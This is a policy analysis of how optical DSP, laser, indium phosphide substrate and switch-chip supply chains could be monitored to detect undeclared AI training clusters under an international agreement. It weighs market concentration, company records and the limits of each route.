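Smaller suppliers outside China include MaxLinear and Credo, both run from California. In 2023, Patel named them among the many companies whose plans threatened Marvell's lead in optical networking. Marvell lists Credo but not MaxLinear as a competitor, though the list covers all of Marvell's products and Marvell does not claim it is complete. A verifier would want both companies' records, because a buyer avoiding Marvell and Broadcom would probably try these suppliers next.

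Nvidia may now be a DSP supplier as well. Burke mentions reports that it is developing a 1.6-terabit DSP and expects to meet about half of its own networking demand with it. Nvidia does not seem to have confirmed this. If true, the records of Marvell and Broadcom will not cover many modules, but a verifier might not lose much information, because Nvidia sells modules, switches and AI chips together and so should know far more than Marvell does about who is building a cluster.

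*Coherent* DSPs belong to a separate market. They serve links of tens to thousands of kilometres and encode data in the phase of the light as well as its strength. Cignal AI reports that Marvell and Cisco's subsidiary Acacia dominated the supply for 400-gigabit pluggable modules, and that Ciena and Nokia are competing for a share at 800 gigabits. Huawei also designs its own. Counting these suppliers would make the DSP market inside data centres look less concentrated than it is. Sales of coherent modules might still interest a verifier, since someone who split a training run across distant sites could need them to connect the sites. Cignal AI expects just over 200,000 ports of the main 800-gigabit coherent type to ship in 2026, so an unexplained order would be easier to spot than one for ordinary modules.

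### What a DSP designer knows about the final user

There are fewer DSP designers than module makers, and monitoring them depends less on China. The American government could require records from Marvell, Broadcom, Nvidia and MaxLinear, and very likely from Credo, without China's cooperation. But almost all the non-Chinese supply depends on that one government, so monitoring DSPs would be close to useless if the United States stayed out of an agreement.

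The number of DSPs follows the number of modules, so a 5,000-chip site accounts for as small a share of DSP shipments as of module shipments. Even if each DSP cost $150, which is only a guess, the site's 20,000 DSPs would come to $3 million, or a thousandth of Marvell's yearly optical revenue. If LightCounting is right that shipments will triple by 2029, the same order will then be a third as large a share of the total.

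DSPs for AI clusters are a little easier to separate from the rest, because each speed has its own part number. Marvell's *PAM Optical DSPs* lists families for lanes of 50, 100 and 200 gigabits, and one chipset for 5G phone networks. A verifier could exclude the 5G chipset and the DSPs that Marvell sells for copper cables, but would have to include the slower data-centre chips because Chinese clusters use them. Marvell gets 74 per cent of its revenue from data centres, but that includes storage controllers and custom processors, so the figure is little help in estimating how many DSPs go into AI clusters.

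Module makers cannot quickly switch DSPs. Burke explains that testing and approval take a long time, and that makers are reluctant to redesign a module once a chip has passed. However, Marvell warns investors that many of its customers design products to accept components from several suppliers. Buyers of finished modules do not face these obstacles and can avoid a monitored designer by ordering a model with a different DSP.

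The biggest weakness is that a DSP designer learns little about the final user. Marvell's target customers are equipment makers and distributors. Its ten largest customers bring in 82 per cent of its revenue, so a verifier would have few names to follow up, but one of them is a distributor that accounts for 37 per cent. The largest direct customer accounts for 14 per cent. Marvell sorts its revenue by market based partly on what it knows about the product its chip will go into, and it calls the result "inherently subjective". Since Marvell has to use judgement to tell data-centre sales from other sales, it is unlikely to know which data centre a chip went to.

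Shipping addresses are little help in finding where DSPs end up. Customers with operations in Asia received about 77 per cent of Marvell's shipments by revenue in fiscal 2026, according to PolicyRisk. Marvell cautions, in a passage of its accounts on edgar.tools, that these destinations do not necessarily show where its end customers are. Most of what it ships to China goes to factories working for companies based elsewhere, and the finished products then leave the country. A DSP might travel from Taiwan to a module factory in Thailand and then to either a data centre in Texas or an undeclared cluster, and Marvell's records would show only Thailand in both cases.

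Marvell's engineers help customers design and test products, and its RELIANT software lets a data-centre operator monitor the health of its links, including the DSPs. But the owner of a hidden cluster would have no reason to install RELIANT, and there is no indication that a DSP sends information to Marvell by itself.

### Following a DSP through a module

Tracing one DSP to its user would take records from at least two companies. The DSP designer knows which module maker or distributor received a batch of chips. The module maker knows who bought each module and may know which chip went into it. An inspector in a data centre could then read a module's serial number and use these records to trace its DSP. Electronics factories commonly record which parts go into which units so that they can trace faults, but it is unclear how many module makers do this for every DSP.

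The standard identity fields in a module's memory do not include the maker or model of its DSP. The *Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS)* (2024), from an industry group called the Optical Internetworking Forum (OIF), sets out what a switch can read from a module. Every module must store a vendor name, a vendor identifier, a part number, a serial number of up to 16 characters and a manufacturing date, though the named vendor may be a reseller. One byte gives the type of laser, with a code for EMLs, which would help an inspector check laser counts. A module can raise an alarm when the software in a signal-processing chip fails, but the alarm does not identify the chip.

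Recording the DSP's model and serial numbers in the module's memory would be technically easy. The same page of memory has 33 spare bytes that vendors can use as they like, enough for 16 characters each. Module makers could start using them without waiting for a new standard, but inspectors would need every maker to use the same layout. OIF (2026) released a newer version of the specification, 5.4, in the spring without announcing any such change.

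Forgery is harder to deal with, since a reseller who rewrites the memory could enter a false DSP number too. A secret cryptographic key inside the module would be a better safeguard. The inspector's equipment would send the module a random number and the module would sign it with the key, so a copied serial number would no longer be enough to pass the check. Nvidia already supports checks of this kind, called *attestation*, in several network cards and in the chip for its NVLink switches, according to the company's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

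In February, OIF (2026) began work on an addition to its specification that would let switches and optical modules authenticate each other. The agreements it approved in the third quarter covered other subjects, according to PIC Magazine's *OIF advances optical interoperability* (2026), so the addition was probably still in draft then. The addition would protect data centres from tampering, but it need not reveal anything about the parts inside a module. For a module to prove which DSP it contains, Marvell or Broadcom would have to put a cryptographic key in the chip itself, and the module would have to pass on the chip's response.

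Without electronic identification, an inspector would have to open the module to identify the DSP. Broadcom's part numbers for Sian3 and Sian2M end in "-DIE", which suggests that it supplies them as bare chips without the usual plastic case. If so, they would have no printed label, and the inspector might need a microscope to find the markings on the silicon. An inspector could do this for a sample of ten modules but not for thousands.

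Even perfect identification requires having a module in hand. It cannot lead inspectors to a building they do not know about unless modules from that building turn up elsewhere, such as at a repair shop or a second-hand dealer. Otherwise, inspectors would need the module maker's sales records to find the building. The DSP designer's records would help mainly by showing whether the module maker's records were complete, since a maker that bought a million DSPs and reported 700,000 modules would have to explain the difference. This check is coarse, because a maker that used 5 million DSPs a year and scrapped 1 per cent would scrap 50,000 chips, enough for two hidden sites.

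Marvell and Broadcom could also get better records from module makers by refusing to sell DSPs to any maker that did not report the serial number and buyer of every module it built with them. Most makers would probably agree, because they cannot redesign their modules quickly. The rule would also cover small makers that a verifier might otherwise never hear of, as long as distributors had to apply it to their own customers.

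Module makers would have good reason to object to giving Marvell their customer lists. In November 2026 Marvell agreed to buy Lumentum for $115 billion. Semiconductor Today's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum for $115bn, expanding total addressable market to $550bn* reports that the deal is expected to close in the first half of 2028. Lumentum makes modules as well as lasers, so Marvell would be collecting information about its competitors' sales. Makers would have to send their reports straight to the verifier, and Marvell would learn only that they had filed them. Some makers might still prefer to switch to Chinese DSPs, and stricter terms would lead more of them to decide that a redesign was worth the cost.

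## Lasers for optical modules

A module maker that disliked Marvell's terms could switch to Chinese DSPs or build linear-drive modules, which have no DSP, but it would still need lasers. Co-packaged optics need lasers too, although the lasers sit elsewhere in the switch. A verifier might therefore try to account for every fast link by monitoring a few laser makers, but it is hard to work out the number of modules from the number of lasers, and laser makers usually know no more than Marvell does about which data centre will use their products.

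### Why silicon needs a separate laser

Tom's Hardware's *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* notes that every silicon photonics platform in production, including those of Nvidia and Broadcom, needs an indium phosphide laser as its light source. An electron in a semiconductor can give off light when it drops from a higher energy band to a lower one. In silicon, the electron must also change its momentum to make this drop. Light carries away almost no momentum, so a vibration of the crystal has to make up the difference, and the electron nearly always loses its energy as heat before that happens. Indium phosphide emits light much more readily because its electrons can drop without changing momentum.

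The energy gap between the two bands sets the wavelength. Indium phosphide's gap of 1.34 electronvolts corresponds to about 925 nanometres (1,240 ÷ 1.34), but most of the links that matter to a verifier use about 1,310 nanometres, where pulses spread least in the fibre. Laser makers reach this longer wavelength by growing thin layers of related alloys, which also contain elements such as gallium and arsenic, on an indium phosphide base. They use this base because its atoms have almost the same spacing as those in the alloys. On plain silicon, the mismatch in spacing would fill the layers with defects.

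In an EML, the laser and the modulator are made of slightly different alloys. The modulator normally lets the laser's light through, but applying a voltage narrows its energy gap enough that it absorbs the light. Because the laser stays on, its light has little noise and a very narrow range of wavelengths. According to TrendForce's *AI Data Center Expansion to Drive Combined Monthly Capacity* (2026), this makes EMLs the best choice for fast links longer than 2 kilometres. Growing the two alloys next to each other is difficult, which helps explain why few companies make EMLs.

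A CW laser has no modulator, so more companies can make it. It usually has to be more powerful than the laser in an EML, because the silicon chip splits its beam between several lanes and loses some of the light. Coherent is developing a 400-milliwatt version for pluggable modules and co-packaged optics.

Very short links can work without indium phosphide lasers. DQIndia's *AI data centers ignite laser shortage wave* mentions a third type of laser, the VCSEL, which module makers use for short distances. VCSELs for these links are usually made of gallium arsenide and reach roughly 100 metres at best at 100 gigabits a lane. A 5,000-chip site could be compact enough to use them for many of its links, and EML and CW laser makers would have no record of those links.

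### From zinc ore to a tested chip

Indium is a by-product of zinc refining, so refiners cannot easily produce more when laser makers want it. Specialists then purify it to 99.9999 per cent, according to *The Material Crunch* (Zhou, 2026). Crystal growers combine it with phosphorus, melt the compound and slowly freeze it into a single crystal, which they slice and polish into wafers called *substrates*. In the next step, *epitaxy*, a machine deposits the alloy layers on the substrate, some only a few nanometres thick. The laser maker etches these layers, adds metal contacts and cuts the wafer into chips less than a millimetre long.

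The finished chips then go through ageing tests, in which the maker runs them hot for long periods to weed out those that would fail early. DQIndia reports that cutting and ageing take so much labour that many CW laser makers hire other firms to do them. Many laser makers also send epitaxy to specialists such as VPEC in Taiwan. A laser may therefore pass through four companies before it reaches a module maker. A verifier could check these companies' records against each other, but some companies count wafers and others count chips.

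Converting wafers to chips requires knowing the wafer size and the *yield* (the proportion of chips that work), both of which are changing. Han (2026), in *InP substrates emerge as strategic asset*, describes a shift towards 4-inch and 6-inch wafers. A 6-inch wafer has four times the area of a 3-inch one. Coherent's chief executive told investors that switching to the larger size had more than quadrupled the number of devices and cut their cost by over half, and that yields on the new line were already better. Substrate makers also lose some of their output. 虎嗅网's *磷化铟衬底价格暴涨250% 国产6英寸技术突破改写供应链格局* (2026) gives a yield of 70 to 75 per cent for a new Chinese process for 6-inch substrates.

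A maker could hide thousands of lasers by understating its yield. Suppose each laser takes up an eighth of a square millimetre, which is a guess at a typical size. A 6-inch wafer then has room for about 140,000 lasers, and if half of them pass every test, it supplies 70,000. The 5,000-chip site would need at most 160,000 lasers for its 20,000 modules, so three wafers would be enough. If the maker reported a yield of 50 per cent but achieved 60, each wafer would supply another 14,000 lasers that a verifier didn't know about. Inspectors would therefore do better to count chips after the ageing tests.

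### Capacity and the supposed duopoly

TrendForce estimated in June that makers of EMLs and CW lasers would have a combined capacity of about 50.7 million chips a month in 2026, double the previous level. It gives only the combined share of the leading firms in each group, but that is enough to calculate a lower bound for the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of squared market shares. The sum is smallest when the leaders are all the same size and every other firm is tiny. For EMLs, three leaders with 24% each give a lower bound of 3 × 24² = 1,728.

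| Lasers | Leading firms | Combined share | Lowest possible index |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMLs | Lumentum, Broadcom, Mitsubishi Electric | About 72% | 1,728 |
| CW lasers | Broadcom, Sumitomo Electric, Coherent, LandMark/LuxNet | About 74% | 1,369 |
| Both kinds together | Broadcom, Lumentum, Sumitomo Electric | 55% | 1,008 |

TrendForce lists the Taiwanese firms LandMark and LuxNet as one entry, probably because LandMark specialises in epitaxy and LuxNet makes chips. Counting them separately would lower the bound for CW lasers to 1,095. The true values are almost certainly higher than the lower bounds, since the leading firms are unlikely to have equal shares. If the three EML makers had 32, 22 and 18 per cent of the market, for example, the index would be at least 1,832, just above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. EML making is therefore probably more concentrated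 than module making, but far less concentrated than DSP making appears to be.

The leaders' home countries matter more to a verifier than the index does. The leading EML makers are all American or Japanese, and the only other home country among the leading CW laser makers is Taiwan. The United States, Japan and Taiwan could therefore require records covering nearly three quarters of each kind of laser without help from China, whose laser makers are in the remainder. Broadcom would be the most useful source because it is a leader in both kinds of laser and also sells DSPs and switch chips. If Marvell completes its purchase of Lumentum, it too will have records on both DSPs and lasers.

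Articles about the shortage often describe Lumentum and Coherent as a duopoly. Zhou credits them with more than 80 per cent of the market for "high-end" indium phosphide optical chips, and Tom's Hardware states that they make most of the world's high-speed lasers for data centres. TrendForce's figures contradict the first claim for EMLs and CW lasers as a whole, and leave little room for the second:

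- In EMLs, Coherent is outside the top three, so its share cannot be larger than Mitsubishi Electric's. Lumentum and Coherent must therefore have less than 72 per cent between them.
- In CW lasers, Coherent ranks behind Broadcom and Sumitomo, and Lumentum is not among the leaders at all. The pair can have at most half of the leaders' 74 per cent, which is 37 per cent.
- In the two kinds together, Coherent is again outside the top three, so the pair has less than 55 per cent.

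The 80 per cent figure might be true of a narrower category, such as EMLs for 200-gigabit lanes, but Zhou does not define "high-end". A verifier who accepted the duopoly claim and monitored only these two companies would miss at least 45 per cent of the world's capacity, including all of Broadcom's.

### What the shortage reveals about buyers

Demand for lasers has exceeded supply since at least 2025, when Lumentum had to ration its output among key customers, according to TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026). Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said at a conference in Paris in July 2026 that the company was shipping over 30 per cent less than customers wanted. Hurlston has an interest in describing the shortage as severe because Lumentum's valuation depends on it. But the gap for EMLs had widened since the start of the year even though Lumentum expected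 to make over 50 per cent more of them in December 2026 than a year earlier, a target listed in BitcoinMiningStock's *Lumentum Holdings Inc. Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*.

TrendForce's *AI Boom Sparks Laser Crunch as Nvidia Tightens Grip on Supply Chain* (2025) reported that Nvidia had reserved so much EML capacity that delivery times stretched beyond 2027. In March 2026, Nvidia invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent. NVIDIA (2026) described the Lumentum agreement as non-exclusive, with a multibillion-dollar purchase commitment and rights to future capacity for advanced laser components. The Coherent agreement, announced the same day, has similar terms and also covers optical networking products (NVIDIA, 2026).

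Other buyers have signed long-term contracts. StatementDog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc (LITE) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary of an investor call, reports that such contracts had taken all of Lumentum's EML capacity until the end of 2027, and that the company would serve customers with contracts first. By November its capacity was effectively sold out, and it had won a second large order for optics on or near the switch chip, with purchase commitments of more than $5 billion (24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026)).

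These contracts could be useful to a verifier because they contain far more information than an ordinary invoice. For example, Semiconductor Today's *Nanjing-based Casela to buy $25.4m of InP wafers from AXT's Tongmei* reports that Casela agreed to buy a fixed quantity of substrates for 2027, with monthly deliveries. It had to pay half the price within 15 business days and the rest by the end of 2026, and it owes a fee if it buys less than 80 per cent of the agreed quantity. A verifier with access to such contracts for lasers could see a year or more ahead who expected to receive the lasers and compare this with what the buyers later reported.

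The named buyers would still be module makers or Nvidia. The owner of a hidden cluster has no reason to buy lasers and would order finished modules from a company that already had an allocation of lasers. Nvidia's contracts come closest to identifying data centres, because Nvidia can match the lasers it reserves with the modules and switches it sells. In other cases, a verifier could use rationing to learn which module makers have lasers to spare, and therefore where to look for unreported sales, but not who bought the modules.

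Rationing also makes monitoring harder in some ways. Customers who expect to receive less than they order may place the same order with several suppliers, so order books are a poor guide to what will be built. Customers who cannot get enough look for new sources, so there will be more firms to monitor by the end of the shortage. DQIndia reports that module makers and cloud companies are seeking secondary suppliers and other designs, and Zhou reports that Nokia, one of Lumentum's largest customers, has bought a plant in Arizona to make indium phosphide chips itself.

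Forecasts differ on when the shortage will end. In April LightCounting expected transceiver shortages to disappear by the end of 2026. That now looks too early for the lasers, since *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) still described indium phosphide as tightly constrained in late November. TrendForce's *InP Shortage Emerges as AI Optical Interconnect Bottleneck* cites analysts who expect it to remain scarce beyond 2027. Coherent plans to more than double its capacity again by the end of 2027, and Lumentum is converting a factory in North Carolina that should start producing in quantity around 2028. *Lumentum电话会* (鲍) reports that Lumentum also expects orders for its most powerful laser chips, which are for co-packaged optics, to rise sharply in the second half of 2027.

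Buyers will therefore probably have to queue for lasers through 2027 and perhaps well into 2028. Governments could easily take longer to negotiate an agreement and set up a monitoring body. Contracts signed during the shortage would still be useful afterwards, because a verifier looking for existing clusters needs several years of records. Laser makers and a government could agree to preserve those records at little cost, without waiting for a treaty.

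### Substrates and China's export controls

The substrate market is more concentrated than the laser market. *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* (Chen and Mo, 2026) reports that Sumitomo and the American firm AXT make almost 80 per cent of the world's indium phosphide substrates, and that JX Advanced Metals, another Japanese firm, makes around 10 per cent. The index is therefore at least about 3,300 (2 × 40² + 10²).

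AXT makes most of its substrates in China, through a subsidiary called Tongmei, so even those it sells in the United States need an export licence, which the Chinese government has required since February 2025. According to Zhou, the rules cover indium phosphide, two indium compounds used in epitaxy, and the related production technology. Tom's Hardware cites an American government estimate that China also produced 760 of the world's 1,100 tonnes of refined indium, the raw material, in 2025.

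Tongmei received its first permits in June 2025, and Chen and Mo found that it still had a large backlog of orders a year later. The average price of a 6-inch wafer had risen by 250 per cent to $5,000 since the controls began. Coherent's chief executive raised the delays in May 2026, when he travelled to China with President Trump's delegation. Liu (2026) reported in *China eases InP substrate exports, lifting compound semiconductor supply* that China released its first batch of substrates for the year at the end of May.

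The relief sped up licences but left the licensing system in place. Companies in the supply chain said the relief was limited (Han (2026), *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply*). In August, suppliers spoke of a further easing but still described the shortage as severe (Liu (2026), *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand*). AXT nevertheless sold a record $30.7 million of indium phosphide in the second quarter, up from $3.6 million a year earlier (Semiconductor Today, *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*). Laser makers are now reserving substrates as their own customers reserve lasers. Coherent has agreed to prepay AXT $22.3 million under a three-year contract (Wang (2026), *InP supply crunch leaves South Korea exposed*), and Lumentum is paying two deposits of $43.5 million each.

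The licences could help with monitoring because Chinese rules require applicants for such exports to document the final user. The Chinese government should therefore know which foreign companies receive AXT's substrates, although these final users are laser makers, not data centres. AXT needs no permit to sell inside China, where it earned over half of its revenue that quarter, so the licensing records would be least complete for the country whose hidden clusters foreign governments are most likely to worry about.

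A verifier probably could not estimate laser output from substrate sales either. Zhou cites a forecast by the consulting firm Yole that factories will be able to make the equivalent of about 750,000 2-inch wafers in 2026, which is the same area as 83,000 6-inch wafers. TrendForce's 50.7 million lasers a month come to 608 million a year, or about 7,300 for each 6-inch wafer, roughly a tenth of the 70,000 in the earlier example. Some of the difference must come from substrates used in photodetectors, telecoms parts and other products. The rest could come from larger chips, lower yields or mistakes in the forecasts, and nothing published shows how much each contributes, so a verifier could not detect three missing wafers this way.

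### How lasers score on the six tests

Laser makers do well on the first test because a few friendly governments have authority over most of the capacity. They do worse on knowing who the final user is. Lumentum and Coherent are partial exceptions because they also make modules. When they put their own lasers in those modules, their records can link the laser to the module's buyer. Other laser makers would normally know only which module maker or distributor bought the laser.

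A verifier could use part numbers to separate data-centre lasers from most other indium phosphide products. Telecoms networks also need indium phosphide products, and 虎嗅网 expects growing demand from lidar, which cars use to sense their surroundings. However, lidar that uses indium phosphide works at 1,550 nanometres. Separating AI clusters from ordinary data centres is harder, because both can use the same modules with the same lasers inside.

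Module makers cannot change lasers quickly. Ageing tests on a new design usually take thousands of hours, and moving from EMLs to CW lasers means redesigning the module around a silicon photonic chip. Even so, DQIndia describes CW lasers and silicon photonics as the main alternative for cloud companies that could not get enough EMLs. A monitor who tracked only EMLs would have missed the purchases that shifted to CW lasers.

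An inspector in a data centre can read the type of laser from a module's memory but cannot easily tell who made the laser. The laser chip is too small for a useful label and sits under other parts. Co-packaged optics could make inspection easier, because some designs put the lasers in separate units that plug into the front of the switch. Technicians can replace these units when a laser fails, so each unit could carry a serial number that an inspector could check against the maker's records.

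Lasers are the worst measure of a cluster's size, and the move to silicon photonics makes them worse. TrendForce expected the industry to ship nearly 63 million modules of 800 gigabits or more in 2026. Those modules would need 504 million lasers if each used eight EMLs, but 126 million if each used two CW lasers. Hsu (2026) reports in *SiPh shifts optical module bottleneck upstream* that the majority of modules at these speeds are already moving to silicon photonics, but "majority" could mean 55 per cent or 85. Each percentage point of error in this share changes the expected number of lasers by 3.8 million, enough EMLs for more than 20 hidden sites.

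Counting EMLs and CW lasers separately removes part of this uncertainty, but the number of CW lasers in a module still depends on its design. A verifier also cannot wait for one kind to replace the other, because Lumentum expects silicon photonics to become the main technology for 1.6-terabit modules while its own EML shipments keep growing strongly. Co-packaged optics will again change how many lasers are needed. Nvidia claims that its switches with co-packaged optics need only a quarter as many lasers as pluggable modules would.

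Module makers could answer most of these questions by reporting the number and type of lasers in each model they sell. But a verifier who could get that information could also ask the makers how many modules they had sold, and to whom.

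## Switch chips from Broadcom and Nvidia

Switch chips avoid the main problem with lasers, because designers publish how much data each model of switch chip can carry. A verifier who knows the number and model of the chips can estimate the network they could form, whatever lasers and DSPs the optical modules contain. A large cluster needs only one of the newest switch chips for every 40 or so AI chips, which is few enough to keep a record of each one. But Broadcom, probably the largest designer of Ethernet switch chips, sells mostly to companies that build switches, and those companies or their resellers sell the switches to the data centre.

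### How capacity and radix set the number of chips

Servers send data in *packets*, short blocks that each begin with a header giving the destination. *SerDes* circuits at the edge of the switch chip turn the fast stream of pulses on each lane into slower parallel streams that the rest of the chip can handle. The chip reads the header, looks up which port leads to the destination and holds the packet in memory if that port is busy. Another SerDes then sends the packet out.

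Training puts heavy demands on switches because the AI chips exchange results at every step and must wait for the last packet to arrive. Cisco claims that its newest chip, the G300, improves job completion time by 28 per cent, partly by sharing its memory among all ports and steering packets around busy paths, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* (2026). IEEE ComSoc's *Broadcom’s Open Ethernet Fabric*, a comparison from November, reports that rival chips have reached the same capacity and now compete on avoiding such delays. Because their capacity is the same, a verifier can treat the newest chips from different designers as roughly interchangeable when estimating the size of a network.

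Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, one of the newest switch chips, handles 102.4 terabits per second. Broadcom (2026) announced in March that it was shipping in production volume. One version has 512 lanes of 200 gigabits per second, and another has 1,024 lanes of 100 gigabits per second. Switch builders group the lanes into ports, so the same chip can have a very different radix in different switches.

| Speed of each port | Ports on one Tomahawk 6 | Lanes per port (200-gigabit version) |
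|---|---|---|
| 1.6 terabits | 64 | 8 |
| 800 gigabits | 128 | 4 |
| 400 gigabits | 256 | 2 |
| 200 gigabits | 512 | 1 |

Doubling a switch chip's capacity can cut the number of chips needed by much more than half. The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs* compares Tomahawk 6 with Tomahawk 5, which has half the capacity and only 64 ports at 800 gigabits per second. One Tomahawk 6 provides 128 such ports, while providing 128 with Tomahawk 5 takes six chips. Four of the six each use 32 ports for servers and the other 32 to connect to the remaining two chips, which link the four together.

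A higher radix can also remove a tier of switches. With 512 ports per switch chip, two tiers can connect 131,072 AI chips (512 × 512 ÷ 2), each with one 200-gigabit link. Tomahawk 5 has 256 ports at that speed and would need three tiers. The Next Platform reports that the Tomahawk 5 network takes 3.3 times as many switches, which works out to 2,560 switch chips instead of 768. A verifier who knew how many switch chips a buyer had, but not which model, could misjudge the cluster's size by a factor of three.

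Most AI chips need more than 200 gigabits per second. Broadcom's product manager told The Next Platform that owners usually reach that speed by building several parallel copies of the network, called *planes*. Four planes give each AI chip 800 gigabits per second and require 3,072 Tomahawk 6 switch chips, about one for every 43 AI chips. A hidden site with 5,000 AI chips would need about 120 switch chips for the same design.

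### Ethernet, InfiniBand and links inside the rack

Switch chips for AI serve three markets, and an order means something different in each. Two of the markets are for links between servers, and the larger of these is Ethernet, a standard that ordinary data centres also use. Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026) estimates that Ethernet accounted for about two thirds of switch sales in AI clusters in the first quarter of 2026. Dell'Oro Group says Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI are all adopting it.

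An Ethernet order is therefore weak evidence of a training cluster unless the switches are fast and the order is large. Speed helps identify AI clusters because 800-gigabit switches made up the vast majority of their Ethernet switches in early 2026, while IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026) puts them at 35.8 per cent of switch revenue across all data centres. A verifier would have to keep raising the speed threshold, since Dell'Oro Group expects most ports in AI clusters to run at 1.6 terabits by 2027 and 3.2 terabits by 2030. Any threshold would also miss clusters on slower links, which are common in China.

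Nvidia controls InfiniBand, a rival to Ethernet that many supercomputing laboratories and some AI centres still prefer (Morgan, 2026, *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking*). Ordinary clouds have little use for it, so a large InfiniBand order is better evidence of a training cluster than an Ethernet order of the same size. But the cluster may not be new. InfiniBand sales more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and Dell'Oro believes that much of the demand came from owners upgrading existing clusters.

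The bigger weakness is that AI clusters don't need InfiniBand. Converge Digest reports that xAI connected the Nvidia AI chips in its Colossus cluster with Ethernet. The owner of a hidden cluster could do the same, and would have a good reason to if InfiniBand orders attracted attention.

The remaining market is for chips that connect AI chips within a rack, or across a few racks, so closely that they can share memory. Nvidia's NVLink dominates this market for now, according to another Converge Digest article. NVLink switch chips have almost no other use, so they are excellent evidence that a building contains AI chips. But a company could buy the same racks one at a time to answer users' queries, which makes the switch chips poor evidence of a large cluster. Nvidia sells the racks with AI chips already installed, so sales records for AI chips should already cover these racks.

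These markets are starting to overlap. Tomahawk 6 can connect 512 AI chips directly to one another, and Arista, an American switch maker, has published Ethernet designs for the rack with partners including AMD, Meta and Microsoft (Cooney, *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric*, 2026). Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026) reports that Ethernet switches for use inside racks entered volume production in the third quarter. A verifier who saw an order for 120 Tomahawk 6 chips would therefore have to ask whether they would connect 5,000 AI chips across a building, fewer AI chips within racks, or the servers of an ordinary cloud.

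### Broadcom's share of the chips

The best-known market figures describe companies that sell switches. IDC, a market research firm, reports that Nvidia had 21.5 per cent of the $10 billion that data centres spent on Ethernet switches in the first quarter of 2026, and Arista had 20.7 per cent. IDC does not give a data-centre share for Cisco, but it reports that Cisco's Ethernet switch sales were $4.5 billion, with 60.5 per cent of that from outside data centres. That leaves data-centre sales of about $1.8 billion, or 18 per cent of the data-centre market.

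Dell'Oro Group (2026) ranks the sellers differently for the second quarter, with the Canadian contract manufacturer Celestica first, Nvidia close behind, then Arista and Cisco. Dell'Oro counts only Ethernet switches in AI clusters, while IDC counts switches in all data centres. The two firms may also treat contract manufacturers differently. Morgan found that IDC no longer discusses those manufacturers' sales in its posts, so he estimated them by assuming their share had stayed about the same.

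Even IDC's own figures are hard to reconcile. It described Nvidia's lead in early 2026 as the company's first, but IDC (2025) had already put Nvidia in the lead for the second quarter of 2025, with a 25.9 per cent share and slightly higher revenue. IDC may have revised the older estimate. A verifier could use such figures to decide which companies to approach, but not to detect missing switches.

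Neither ranking shows who designed the chips. Nvidia uses its own chips and Cisco mostly does too, but Arista builds most of its data-centre switches around Broadcom's, as do many contract manufacturers. The most specific estimate of Broadcom's share is about 80 per cent, which Rallies' *Broadcom Debuts Quantum-Safe Gen8 128G Fibre Channel Platforms* attributes to JPMorgan Chase. This is weak evidence because the figure is second-hand, undated and covers chips for routers as well as switches. The same article gives Tomahawk 6's speed as 12.8 terabits per second, an eighth of the true figure, probably from confusing bytes with bits.

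IDC's figures allow a rough check. If Nvidia and Cisco used only their own chips, switches with other companies' chips would make up about 61 per cent of data-centre switch revenue (100 − 21.5 − 18). Huawei also designs switch chips, and its Ethernet switch sales of $895 million would be 9 per cent of the market if they all went to data centres. Switches with chips from Broadcom, Marvell and smaller designers would therefore make up between 52 and 61 per cent.

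Broadcom's share of chips could still be higher. Contract manufacturers tend to charge less for a given capacity than Nvidia or Cisco, so a share of switch revenue would understate Broadcom's share of chips. Cisco also uses some Broadcom chips. JPMorgan may have counted only chips that designers sell to other companies, which would leave out nearly all the chips Nvidia and Cisco make for themselves. "More than half" is about as precise as the evidence allows, and 80 per cent looks too high for the market as a whole.

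### Cisco, Marvell and the cloud companies

Cisco is the main alternative to Broadcom and Nvidia. It uses its G300 chip, which has the same capacity as Tomahawk 6, in its own switches, so its sales records should trace chips closer to the final user than Broadcom's do. Dell'Oro ranked it fourth in AI clusters in the second quarter but found it had gained the most share. Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks* reports that the largest cloud companies placed AI orders worth $9.3 billion with Cisco in its 2026 fiscal year. That total probably includes optical equipment as well as switches.

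Marvell sells the Teralynx line of switch chips. When Broadcom launched Tomahawk 6 in 2025, The Next Platform expected Cisco and Nvidia to catch up first, then Marvell, then the smaller designer Xsight Labs. Marvell says large cloud companies around the world run many switches with its chips, but gives no number. A verifier would want Marvell's records for the same reason it would want those of the smaller DSP designers.

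The large cloud companies often design their own switches but, according to LightCounting, rely on outside suppliers for the chips. There is little evidence that any of them makes its own Ethernet switch chips. In 2021 The Next Platform asked whether Amazon was about to, but Amazon does not appear to have confirmed it. Even if one of them did, a verifier would lose little, because these companies own some of the world's most visible data centres. The chips would matter only if the company also supplied them to others or built an undeclared site for itself.

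### Few firms and few chips

Broadcom, Nvidia, Cisco and Marvell are all American, so the American government could require records covering nearly all fast switch chips designed outside China. If Broadcom had 50 per cent of the market, which is a cautious figure, and Nvidia and Cisco had the shares of switch revenue above, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be at least 3,280, well above the American threshold. As with DSPs, the drawback is that monitoring would depend almost entirely on the United States.

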